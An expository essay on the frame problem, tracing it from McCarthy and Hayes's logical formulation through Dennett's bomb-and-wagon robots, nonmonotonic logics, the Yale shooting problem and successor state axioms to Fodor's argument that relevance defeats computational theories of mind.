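# The frame problem and how agents with limited resources choose what to model

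## The frame problem and the three questions it names

The frame problem concerns how a reasoner keeps track of a changing world. It began in artificial intelligence (AI) in 1969 as a technical problem. A program that reasons by logic needs statements of what each action changes, and researchers found that they also had to state the far greater number of things each action leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the same name for the broader puzzle of how a mind that knows a great deal finds and uses the few useful pieces of its knowledge in time to act. Solving the technical problem need not solve the broader one, and much of the literature is hard to follow without knowing which one a writer means.

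Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) introduced the broader puzzle with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb goes off. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, has a method for tagging consequences as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, apparently idle. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications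 it has found irrelevant and listing each one, and the bomb goes off again.

R2D1 fails, even though its designers' idea looks right, because a robot cannot tag a consequence as irrelevant without first deriving and examining it, so the sorting takes about as much work as the deducing did. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, calls this a divide-and-conquer strategy in which the dividing already takes too much work. On Dennett's account, the robots need a design that actually ignores most of what they know and works with a well-chosen portion, without going through everything to choose it.

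### Three questions

The story combines three questions, one of which is about logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example. A program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious repair is to add a frame axiom, a statement that a given action does not change a given property. But most actions leave most properties alone, so a program with 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000 frame axioms. The logical frame problem is how to state the effects of actions in logic without a separate statement for each thing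 an action leaves unchanged. Logicians now have several workable answers, most of which let the program assume that a property persists unless it has information to the contrary.

Dennett's robot R1D1 can easily prove that the walls keep their colour; its mistake is to spend time on the proof. None of his robots blows up because it lacks a frame axiom. R1D1's problem is computational, and it would remain even if the logic were perfect. The computational question is how an agent can update its beliefs after an action without checking each of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It must update its record of where the cup is, but not its records of the room temperature, the date or the colour of the teapot. A robot with a few dozen records can check them all, but one that knows as much as a person would have to check an enormous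 number every time it turned a motor. Most classical, symbol-using AI programs change only the records that the action directly concerns, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. This takes little computation, but it can leave records wrong: if there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's records still place the spoon in the cupboard.

Even a fast robot still has to work out whether the spoon matters. If the robot is making tea, moving the cup matters because the robot can now fill it. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the move matters because it uncovers a patch of shelf. The action has the same effects in both cases, but different effects are relevant. The epistemological question, usually called the relevance problem, is how an agent finds what matters to a task when anything it knows might matter.

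Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, matches the questions to the robots, reading R1D1's failure as the computational one and R2D1's as a failure to see that relevance depends on context. The second reading fits the story less well. Nothing in Dennett's story suggests that R2D1's tags are wrong. They may all be correct, and the robot still runs out of time, so its problem is computational, like R1D1's. R1 is the robot that considers the wrong things, because it thinks quickly about very little and leaves out the bomb. Chow insists on the same distinction, noting that a method can limit how much information an agent considers without ensuring that it is the right information. An agent needs both, but the obvious way of improving one makes the other worse, as happened when the designers made R1 more thorough and produced R1D1, which ran out of time.

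### How the name changed hands

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the frame problem in 1969, in a paper on the use of logic in AI. The word "frame" came from geometry. McCarthy explained in a draft of *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) that the idea was to attach the properties of objects to something like a co-ordinate frame, so that a change in one co-ordinate would leave the others as they were. He thought "persistence problem" might have been a better name, and in another draft he conceded that the original paper had not explained the matter clearly enough. The name probably added to the confusion, because "framing" also suggests drawing a border around the information one means to consider. Chow glosses the word in this second sense, which is much closer to what the philosophers went on to discuss.

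Dennett took up the term in *Brainstorms* (1978), where he asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world can update them when it acts so that they stay roughly accurate. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, asked nearly the same thing in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), namely how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-evaluate, given what the robot has set out to do. By 1987 Fodor was equating the frame problem with the problem of how the cognitive mind works. In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, Dietrich and Fields (1995) describe the change as a move from a standpoint outside the machine to one inside it. The problem was first a designer's, who has to find an adequate way of writing down the effects of actions, and became that of the machine, which has to revise its own beliefs correctly and without wasting effort.

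Hayes and McDermott both objected that the philosophers' puzzles had no connection with the original frame problem, according to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998). "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas," Hayes wrote in 1987, in a remark Gryz quotes in a footnote. McCarthy was milder in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), his notes on Dennett's essay. He proposed keeping the name for the narrow problem and inventing a more descriptive one for the generalization, and he liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem".

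This complaint about the word seems fair, and Dennett more or less admitted it. In his essay he apologizes to McCarthy and Hayes for joining those who had appropriated their term, and he borrows Hayes's phrase for the broader problem, "the whole pudding". His reason for taking the name was that if each solution to the narrow problem only moves the difficulty elsewhere in the broad one, the name might as well go to the part nobody can solve. Philosophers were not the only ones to stretch the term. Dietrich and Fields quote two AI researchers who had already moved to the inside view: Raphael, who in 1976 defined the frame problem as that of maintaining an appropriate informational context during problem-solving, and Doyle, who in 1980 described it as the problem of updating beliefs efficiently. The broader problem also remains whatever it is called. Lormand, who thinks its resemblance to the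 original is superficial, still holds that someone has to meet the philosophers' challenges if human thought is to be explained as computation.

### Agents, models and the cost of thinking

Stating the problem generally requires a few terms, most of them from decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs about the world, such as a person, a robot or a program. A variable is a feature of the situation that can take different values, such as where the bomb is or whether the door opens inwards. A model of a task is a set of variables and an account of how they depend on one another and on the agent's actions. The full model includes everything the agent knows that could bear on the task, while a partial model leaves some of that out.

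Agents are usually unsure of the values of their variables, and a probability, a number from 0 to 1, expresses how likely a given value is. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that has perfect knowledge of this kind. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wagon's wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. All of these are correct, and the robot is no better off, because it still has to find the one about the bomb. Dennett uses the example to argue that the frame problem is not the old problem of induction, the problem of what one may infer about the future from past experience. An agent could have solved induction completely and still be unable to lay hands on the right belief at the right moment. (Some philosophers disagree. James Fetzer argued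 in 1991 that the frame problem is a special case of induction, a view that Hayes disputed.)

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose rescuing the battery has a utility of 100 for the robot, being blown up has a utility of −1,000, and walking away has a utility of 0. The robot can pull the wagon out, which is quick, or lift the battery off and carry it, which is slow enough to leave a 5 per cent chance of still being in the room when the bomb explodes. Carrying the battery then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. In a partial model with no variable for whether the bomb travels with the wagon, pulling looks certain to succeed and scores 100, so the robot pulls. If the model includes that variable, with Dennett's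 probability, pulling scores 0.997 × (−1,000) + 0.003 × 100, or −996.7, so the robot carries the battery instead.

So one added variable has reversed the decision. Adding a variable for whether the wheels squeak would not have changed it, since squeaking makes no difference to how well the robot does, but would have doubled the number of cases to work through. Ten such variables with two values each multiply the cases by 1,024. A program can skip them if it has already determined that they make no difference, but that is what it was running to determine.

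Reasoning uses time, memory and computational steps. A computation is tractable if an agent can finish it within a realistic amount of time and memory. What is realistic depends on the task, and the robots must finish before the fuse runs out. Dennett says that a creature that can solve any problem given a million years is not intelligent at all.

### Counting the subsets

Suppose an agent knows thirty facts and wants to build the best partial model it can from them. Each fact is either in or out, so there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824, possible selections. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take over twelve days, and each further fact doubles the time. With a hundred facts there are about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup> selections, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

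Testing the facts one at a time would take thirty tests instead of a billion, but it works only if whether each fact matters doesn't depend on the others. Gryz gives a variation on the robot story that shows why this condition may fail. If the temperature outside the room were −100 °C, the cold would freeze the bomb and R1's plan would be safe. If the agent tests the temperature by adding it to a model that omits the bomb's place on the wagon, pulling the wagon still looks like a good plan, so the agent discards the temperature as irrelevant. But the temperature does matter when the model also includes the bomb's place on the wagon. That fact in turn depends on another, since the bomb's place on the wagon would not matter if the battery were on the floor.

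Another way to reduce the work is to consider only small selections of facts. Thirty facts yield only 4,525 selections of one, two or three, which a computer can check almost instantly. But an agent knows far more than thirty facts. In 1984 a project called Cyc began entering common sense into a computer by hand, including the facts that water flows downhill and that one cannot walk through a closed door. Gryz reports that the plan called for around 100 million assertions, and that the staff had entered over a million by the end of the first six years. A million facts yield about 1.67 × 10<sup>17</sup> selections of three. Checking a billion of these a second would take more than five years for a single decision, even assuming that no decision depends on four facts together.

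These numbers count only against exhaustive search. In 1954, mathematicians solved a 49-city tour exactly without listing every route, using a method that exploited the structure of distances on a map. Gryz illustrates intractability with the task of finding the shortest route through fifty cities and says that no computer could solve it in our lifetime, but that is true only of a computer that tries every route. Counting subsets can't show whether an agent's knowledge also has a structure that would let the agent reach the relevant facts without visiting the others.

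## Stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, encountered the frame problem while trying to prove that one person could telephone another by looking up the number and then dialling it. They wrote down what each step achieves, and assumed that the caller has a telephone and a phone book and that the other person is at home. These premises did not prove that the two would end up in conversation, because they did not guarantee that the telephone would still be there, or the other person still at home, after the caller had looked up the number. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding that looking up a number changes neither fact. They admitted that such additions were "quite ad hoc" and calculated how many a longer plan would need.

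### The situation calculus

They used the situation calculus, which describes change in terms of situations, actions and fluents. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe one completely, so a program has only some facts about it. An action leads from one situation to another. A fluent is a property whose value can differ between situations, such as the colour of a block or whether it is raining in a certain place. *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject (Soutchanski, 2025) uses a later version in which a situation is a history, meaning the sequence of actions performed since the start. In that notation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s.

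The example of the painted object then needs two effect axioms, one for each action:

- colour(x, do(paint(x, c), s)) = c
- position(x, do(move(x, p), s)) = p

In the initial situation, S0, object A is red and in the house. Painting it blue leads to S1, and then moving it to the garden leads to S2. The first axiom yields colour(A, S1) = Blue and the second yields position(A, S2) = Garden. Neither axiom yields a colour for A in S2.

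More computing time would not help, because a conclusion follows logically from premises only if it is true in every possible case where they are true. In a world where every object turns green when someone moves it, painted objects still take the colour of the paint, and moved objects still end up where someone moves them. Both axioms hold in that world, but A is green in S2, so "A is blue" does not follow from them. The axioms also do not settle where A is in S1, because they allow painting to change an object's location.

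Two frame axioms close these gaps:

- colour(x, do(move(x, p), s)) = colour(x, s)
- position(x, do(paint(x, c), s)) = position(x, s)

They are enough for A. If there is a second object, B, the program needs more, because nothing stated so far rules out that painting A also changes the colour of B.

In general, M actions and N properties need almost MN frame axioms, one for each pair in which the action does not change the property. If 100 actions each change three of 500 properties, the designer needs 49,700 frame axioms in addition to 300 effect axioms. Soutchanski puts the worst case at about twice MN, since one axiom must state that a true property stays true and another that a false one stays false. These axioms include statements that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a door or when a country elects a new prime minister. Each new action requires up to 500 more, and if the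 designer forgets one, some sound plan becomes impossible to prove.

There are ways to shorten the list of frame axioms. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, mentions Robert Kowalski's method of treating fluents as objects, which lets one statement cover all the fluents a given action leaves unchanged. But a short frame axiom can still be false. Schubert points out that in a world with other people, the person an agent means to call may go out while the agent is consulting the phone book.

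### A default that ordinary logic cannot state

People seem to rely on the law of inertia, the default assumption that a property stays as it was unless something is known to change it. Ordinary logic cannot state such a rule because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Suppose the designer writes that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged, and later adds that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. The old conclusion still follows, and it contradicts the new one.

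The designer can put the exception into the rule, so that moving an object preserves its colour unless the destination is a pot of paint. The program must then prove that the garden is not a pot of paint before it can conclude anything about A. One such proof is manageable, but the exceptions have no natural end. For the telephone call, McCarthy and Hayes listed a page missing from the book, a blind caller, a number someone had inked out and a phone system out of order. They remarked that one could think of as many more as one wished. In ordinary logic, a program would have to rule out every one before it could conclude that the call would succeed.

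A nonmonotonic logic lets a program draw a conclusion because its information doesn't contradict it, and withdraw the conclusion if later information does. McCarthy and Hayes sketched such a logic in 1969, using the operators "normally", "consistent" and "probably", and warned that the ideas were tentative and might prove useless. Two developed versions appeared in 1980, McCarthy's circumscription and Raymond Reiter's default logic. Gryz shows that a single rule in default logic can replace all the frame axioms. The rule lets a program conclude that a fact still holds after an action if the fact held before and it is consistent to assume that it still does.

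Circumscription works by minimising exceptions. The designer adds a term, "abnormal", and one general axiom stating that a fact which holds before an event also holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal case that fits the axioms. A case is minimal if no other case that fits the axioms has the same abnormalities with one or more removed. In the painting example, a case in which moving A turns it green contains an abnormality that the axioms don't require. Circumscription discards that case, and A ends up blue, as intended.

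Circumscription does less well with A's position in S1. In the intended case, A stays in the house until someone moves it, and the abnormality is that the move takes it out of the house. In another case, painting A transports it to the garden, and the later move changes nothing. The abnormality is then that painting takes A out of the house. Each case has an abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is smaller, and circumscription keeps both. Lifschitz reports in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that McCarthy's proposal had trouble with a similar domain. McCarthy had described a world of blocks that one can move and paint, and hoped that all its minimal cases would be sensible, but some were not.

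### The Yale shooting problem

A simpler counterexample became the famous one. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, both at Yale University, considered a person, usually called Fred, and a gun. Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots Fred. There are four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
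4. Any fact that holds before an event holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But two cases are minimal:

| | Expected case | Unexpected case |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
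| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | Shooting ends Fred's being alive | Waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

Every case has at least one abnormality. The gun is loaded after the loading, by axiom 2. If it is still loaded after the wait, the shooting produces an abnormality by axiom 3, and if it is not, the waiting has produced one by axiom 4. Both cases in the table therefore have the fewest abnormalities possible, so minimising change gives no reason to prefer either and doesn't settle whether Fred is alive or dead at the end.

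Hanks and McDermott explain how the unexpected case arises. A reasoner who starts at the beginning and assumes at each step that nothing abnormal happens concludes that Fred dies. A reasoner who starts at the end first assumes that the shot left Fred alive. The gun must then have been unloaded when it was fired, and since it was loaded earlier, the waiting must have unloaded it. Circumscription does not specify an order for making these assumptions.

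Yoav Shoham proposed selecting the cases in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. It then follows that Fred dies and that A stays in the house until someone moves it. Hanks and McDermott accept that this captures the simple idea of persistence, but doubt that it works in general. If several years passed between loading and shooting, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also object that circumscription was supposed to offer one general rule that minimises the right things in any problem. If someone must first work out which conclusions are sensible and then find a criterion that delivers them, the conclusions come from that criterion and not from the general rule. This objection seems right to me only for circumscription, and default logic later fared better than they expected.

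Hanks and McDermott reported the same two outcomes in default logic. But Lifschitz points out that they kept the axioms about abnormality and replaced circumscription with a default, so they did not test Reiter's own rule for persistence. Reiter's rule became more promising after 1987, when researchers noticed that Prolog, a programming language already in wide use, was in effect a partial implementation of default logic. In Prolog-like rules, statements about effects work in only one direction. From "Bob enters the room" a program can derive "Bob is in the room", but it cannot derive from Bob's absence that he did not enter. This removes the unexpected Yale outcome, because the program cannot infer from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded. No other rule makes the gun unloaded, so it stays loaded and Fred dies. Programs called answer set solvers now do this kind of reasoning, and Lifschitz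 credits them with turning Reiter's rule into a basis for important applications.

### Listing the causes of each change

Other researchers avoided defaults by writing axioms that list, for each property, the actions that can change it. These lists are usually short, because most actions leave a given property, such as an object's colour, unchanged. Andrew Haas proposed such axioms in 1987, and Schubert developed them under the name of explanation closure. In Schubert's example, a man, a robot and a cat are in a room. The man walks across it, and the robot picks up a box with the cat inside and carries it somewhere else. To prove that the cat is still the same colour, one needs only the axiom that nothing in this room changes colour unless someone paints or dyes it, and the fact that nobody did. The proof requires no axioms about walking or carrying, and ordinary monotonic logic is enough.

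Schubert also argues that the method avoids conclusions for which there is no evidence. Suppose a robot drops an object that will break if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. Minimising change favours the case in which nothing breaks, which implies that the object was not fragile. An explanation closure axiom states only that if an object breaks, the robot dropped it, so it correctly leaves open whether this one broke. Schubert makes clear that one cannot in general derive such an axiom from the statement of what dropping does, because it is a further fact about the domain that someone has to know.

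Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined the effects and the closure into a single successor state axiom for each fluent. Soutchanski gives the one for colour, which is equivalent to this:

colour(x, do(a, s)) = c ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ [∀d (a = paint(x, d) → d = c) ∧ colour(x, s) = c]

In words, x has colour c after an action exactly when either the action was painting x that colour, or x already had colour c and the action was not painting it a different colour. The axiom holds for every object x, colour c, situation s and action a.

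To find the colour of A in S2, the program sets a to move(A, Garden). The first alternative fails because moving is not painting, and the second gives A the colour it had in S1. The action that led to S1 was paint(A, Blue), so A was blue in S1 and is still blue in S2. The same axiom shows that B, which nobody painted, has kept its colour throughout.

The frame axioms are still there, in compressed form. Under the closure part of the axiom, if x had colour c and the action a was not painting x a different colour, then x still has colour c. Since a can be any action, this replaces separate axioms about moving, opening doors and electing prime ministers. Soutchanski counts one axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action, so 500 fluents and 100 actions need 600 axioms, compared with about 100,000 if the frame axioms are written separately. This count leaves out the axioms stating that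 actions with different names are different, which are needed to infer that moving is not painting. A hundred actions form 4,950 pairs, though Schubert covers them all with a general schema.

Successor state axioms avoid the Yale problem. An axiom for the gun might be that it is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor firing it. Waiting neither unloads nor fires the gun, so it is still loaded when someone fires it.

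All this depends on what Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption, that the listed causes of a change are the only ones. The axiom for colour lists only painting. If the designer later adds a dyeing action that gives an object the colour of the dye, this contradicts the old axiom, which implies that a red object stays red when someone dyes it green. The designer has to rewrite the axiom each time the list of causes turns out to be too short. So the designer, rather than the logic, now has to deal with the open-ended exceptions that made the law of inertia so hard to state.

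### Indirect effects and unlisted preconditions

Reiter put the word "Sometimes" in his subtitle, and Soutchanski explains that the solution covers only actions that happen one at a time, have definite results and are treated as having no duration. It therefore excludes flipping a coin or pushing an object steadily from one place to another. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add, in lecture slides on the situation calculus, that the basic version cannot represent unnamed events or hidden outside causes. Researchers have since extended the method to several of these cases. Two further difficulties concern the lists themselves.

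The ramification problem is how to handle the indirect effects of an action. When someone moves the bottom block of a stack, for example, the blocks above it move too. The natural way to express this is a general constraint, such as that things in or on an object are wherever the object is. But this constraint can conflict with the successor state axiom for position. If the axiom allows a thing to change place only when someone moves that thing itself, then when someone moves a full cup, the axiom implies that the contents stay behind, while the constraint implies that they move with the cup. To avoid the contradiction, the designer must work out the consequences of the constraint beforehand and write them into the axiom. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that designers can always do this, but notes that it is manageable when the dependencies are not circular. McIlraith (1997), in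 *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, treats a restricted class of theories with such constraints, and observes that constraints also impose extra preconditions on actions. For instance, if only one block fits on top of another, an agent cannot put a block on one that is already covered.

The qualification problem is how to state the conditions under which an action is possible. In the blocks world, an agent can move one block onto another if the two are different and neither has anything on top of it. A real block might also be glued down, too heavy or too hot to hold, and the list of such conditions is endless, as it was for the telephone call. Soutchanski ignores the "minor" ones and assumes that the listed preconditions are complete. This is a sensible way to build a system, but the designer has to judge which conditions are minor.

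### Letting sleeping dogs lie

A program with a short set of axioms can still be slow, because it might have to prove, fact by fact, what an action left unchanged. McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy avoids these proofs by changing only the records that an action directly concerns. Each action comes with instructions for which records to remove and which to add, and keeping the rest takes no computation. If moving a cup changes two records, the program makes two edits, whether the database holds a hundred records or a million.

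STRIPS, an influential early planning program, worked this way, and some researchers regarded its method as a trick that logic could not justify. Schubert showed that the method is logically sound under suitable conditions. If explanation closure axioms list every action that could have changed a record, and none of those actions occurred, the program can correctly leave the record alone. The method can fail if the list is wrong or incomplete.

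If the list is too short, the robot's records can be wrong, as with the spoon in the teacup, which they still place in the cupboard. A program could avoid this by using McCarthy and Hayes's law that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. It would store only that the spoon is in the cup and the cup is in the cupboard, and infer the spoon's location when needed. When the cup moves, the program then has to update only the cup's location. This requires more reasoning later, though, and Schubert notes that detecting an indirect effect can take any number of steps.

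This works because the designer foresaw that things are often inside other things. Some relations, such as Schubert's example of being next to something, are harder to arrange in advance. When a robot pushes a chair across a room, the chair moves away from some things and ends up next to others, and it is hard to write effect axioms that capture all of these changes without an exact geometrical description of the room. A program that leaves its old records of what is next to what unchanged will soon have many false ones.

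### What the solution takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved" and reports that even researchers who work strictly in logic no longer consider it a serious obstacle. Gryz, however, holds that no answer to the Yale shooting problem fully succeeded, and cites Leora Morgenstern's 1996 verdict that every solution to the frame problem had failed in at least one respect. The two judgements partly rest on different standards. Successor state axioms and the later form of Reiter's defaults both solve the 1969 problem wherever someone can list the causes of each change. A logic that also handled every combination of simultaneous actions, chance and continuous change would be a much larger achievement, and it seems fairer to call its absence unfinished work in the logic of action than a failure to solve the original problem.

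None of these methods gives an agent a way to select what to think about. The designer chooses the objects, actions and fluents before the program runs, and writes down which actions can change which fluents. The axiom for colour is short because the designer already knew that paint affects colour and elections do not. Even the law of inertia depends on such choices. Fodor objected that most actions leave most properties unchanged only if one has picked sensible properties to count. The axioms then entail where the cup is, what colour it is and which shelf is now empty, but nothing in them marks which of these facts is relevant to making tea.

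Schubert saw this limit in his own proposal, and suggested that its "ultimate limitation" might be the lack of a uniform way to decide what can affect what in a given domain, especially when an agent has a large store of general knowledge and must work out where the present situation begins and ends. He also noticed that people easily list likely causes. When asked why the grass is wet, they think almost at once of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and few other causes are likely. He took this as evidence that lists of causes are a natural form of knowledge, and as a reason to give machines similar ones. But his axioms only record such lists after a person has produced them, and do not explain how the person thought of those four causes so quickly.

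## Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant to anything

Fodor argued that we cannot specify in advance what may be relevant to a question, and that no kind of computation we understand can therefore explain how people decide what to believe. For example, a woman who finds her lawn wet on a dry morning will probably think first of the sprinkler. But if she remembers that workmen were digging up the road the day before, she may suspect a burst pipe, and if she knows the neighbours have just bought a paddling pool, she may suspect their children. She can make these connections without having been told beforehand that roadworks and paddling pools are relevant to wet grass. Fodor made this argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in a 1987 essay called "Modules, frames, fridgeons, sleeping dogs and the music of the spheres", and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000).

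Fodor was criticising a theory that he had himself helped to found. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is computation on mental representations, which work like sentences in an inner language. He expected the theory to succeed for perception and fail for thinking, and in 1983 he announced a "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science". Deise (2008), in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, reconstructs the argument from all three works. In outline, it goes like this:

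1. People at least sometimes settle what to believe rationally, in the way that scientists confirm a hypothesis.
2. Reasoning of this kind is isotropic, which means that any belief may turn out to bear on any other.
3. It is also "Quinean", which means that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.
4. A computation responds only to the local form of the representations it operates on.
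5. So a computation that settled beliefs would either have to consult everything the agent believes or be limited in advance to part of it.
6. Consulting everything is intractable.
7. A process limited in advance to part of the agent's beliefs is encapsulated, so it is neither isotropic nor Quinean.
8. Therefore no computation of a kind we know how to build settles beliefs as people do.

### Isotropic, Quinean and encapsulated processes

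Fodor's example of isotropy is that botany could in principle constrain astronomy, "if only we could think of ways to make them connect". The two do connect, because the carbon in tree rings records the Sun's past activity. Before anyone knew this, an astronomer had no obvious reason to study trees.

Deise finds two grounds in Fodor's work for thinking that individual minds are isotropic too. The first is introspection, which suggests that a person can bring any two thoughts together. The second is the history of science, in which someone turns out to have reasoned across every boundary that theorists propose between two areas of knowledge. Deise's own example pairs the AAA, the American motoring organisation, with zymurgy, the study of fermentation. He points out that somebody has now thought about the two together, even if nobody had before.

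The word "Quinean" refers to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an observation conflicts with our beliefs, we can revise them in many different places, and the choice depends on how well all of them would then fit together. Fodor imagines two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions about everything anyone can think of to test, including algae. One may still have better support because it is simpler or requires fewer changes to what scientists already believe. An agent could have access to each of its beliefs, one at a time, and still be unable to judge which theory has better support, because simplicity is a property of the beliefs taken together.

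Some mental processes have neither property. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, describes a module as a special-purpose computer with its own database. It is encapsulated, meaning that it cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the process that estimates their length has no access to the measurement. The blink reflex is also encapsulated. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, even if you are certain the friend would never hurt you. Fodor thinks encapsulation suits perception, because perception has to be fast and wishful thinking about what is there could be fatal. A chess move, by contrast, may depend on anything the player believes or wants, including a wish to let the opponent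 win.

Step 4 concerns how computers work. From "the battery is on the wagon and the bomb is on the wagon", a program can derive "the bomb is on the wagon" by splitting the sentence at the word "and". The program doesn't need to know anything about bombs or look at any other sentence. But the simplicity of a theory isn't contained in any single sentence, so this kind of operation seems unable to detect it.

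An agent that cannot consult everything has to stop at some point. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and said that the frame problem was the same problem from an engineer's perspective. Suppose a robot has a million beliefs and has checked 10,000 of them without finding any fault in its plan. It may reasonably conclude that beliefs which would upset the plan are rare, but a single one is enough to upset it, and the next belief it checks could be the one about the bomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot can safely assume that the rest of the world is unchanged only after it has revised every belief the action affects, and it has no obvious way to tell when it has done that.

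### Whether people think as science does

Steps 2 and 3 describe science, and Fodor applies them to the individual mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work* that this credits common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, so the gap between human thought and computer models may be illusory. Science can be isotropic because it is slow and involves many people. A botanist who knows nothing about stars can publish a result that an astronomer comes across twenty years later. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, go further and say that an isolated individual has no chance of making a true scientific discovery, and that only long collective efforts begin to show the kind of rationality Fodor attributes to each of us.

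This objection works against Fodor's most impressive examples but not the ordinary ones. The woman with the wet lawn connects it with the roadworks in a few seconds, on her own. Fodor also points out that people routinely compare the simplicity of plans, as when someone decides to drive to a wedding instead of taking two trains and a ferry. So everyday thought does seem to be isotropic, in the sense that any belief can be relevant on some occasion. It doesn't follow that every belief is relevant on every occasion, and the argument requires something close to that to show that an agent must consult all its beliefs.

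Deise thinks that Quine's picture may commit Fodor to the stronger claim. If every belief connects with every other, even if only through the central ones, then each lends some support to all the rest. But a belief can bear on a question without affecting a decision. In the story of the battery, a belief that lowered the probability of the bomb moving with the wagon from 0.997 to 0.996 would be relevant in Quine's sense, but carrying the battery out by hand would still be a much better plan. An agent could therefore ignore nearly everything it believes and still choose correctly, provided it ignored the right things.

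### Global properties and local form

In 2000 Fodor offered a version of the argument that does not depend on how much work searching takes. A mental sentence has the same form wherever it occurs, so if its form determined how much it complicates a plan, it would complicate every plan equally. But the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Since people take such differences into account when they plan, Fodor concluded that their thinking must depend on something besides form, and that the computational theory is therefore false.

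Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, reply that the same contribution can have different effects depending on what it is added to. A gram of matter added to the Moon hardly alters its size, but a gram added to a star on the brink of collapse may alter it enormously. They also use shapes made of squares, measuring each shape's complexity by its number of sides. Three squares in an L have six sides, and adding a fourth to fill the corner leaves four. Adding the same square to the middle of a row of three increases the number from four to eight. Similarly, a program could measure a plan's complexity by counting its steps. The sentence about the wind would add steps to a plan that contained "sail" but none to a plan that contained "drive".

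They add that Fodor's own definition undermines his argument. He defined the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines how much it complicates any given theory. By that definition, a belief with one fixed simplicity may still complicate some theories greatly and others hardly at all, though he said a fixed property could not do this.

This objection seems to refute the 2000 version of the argument as Fodor stated it. The older argument still stands, because a program that counts the steps in a plan has to read the whole plan. That is easy when the plan has twenty steps. But to measure the simplicity of everything the agent believes, the program has to read all of those beliefs, which again raises the question of how much computation this takes. Ludwig and Schneider themselves treat the relevance problem as a separate problem that their objection does not address.

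### Fast access to a large store

Step 6, Fodor's claim that consulting everything is intractable, rests on step 3, which implies that one cannot assess beliefs separately. Reading every belief once need not take long, since a computer that examined a billion a second would get through a million in a thousandth of a second. The task becomes unmanageable if beliefs matter only in combination, as the temperature outside the robot's room mattered only in a model that also included the bomb's place on the wagon.

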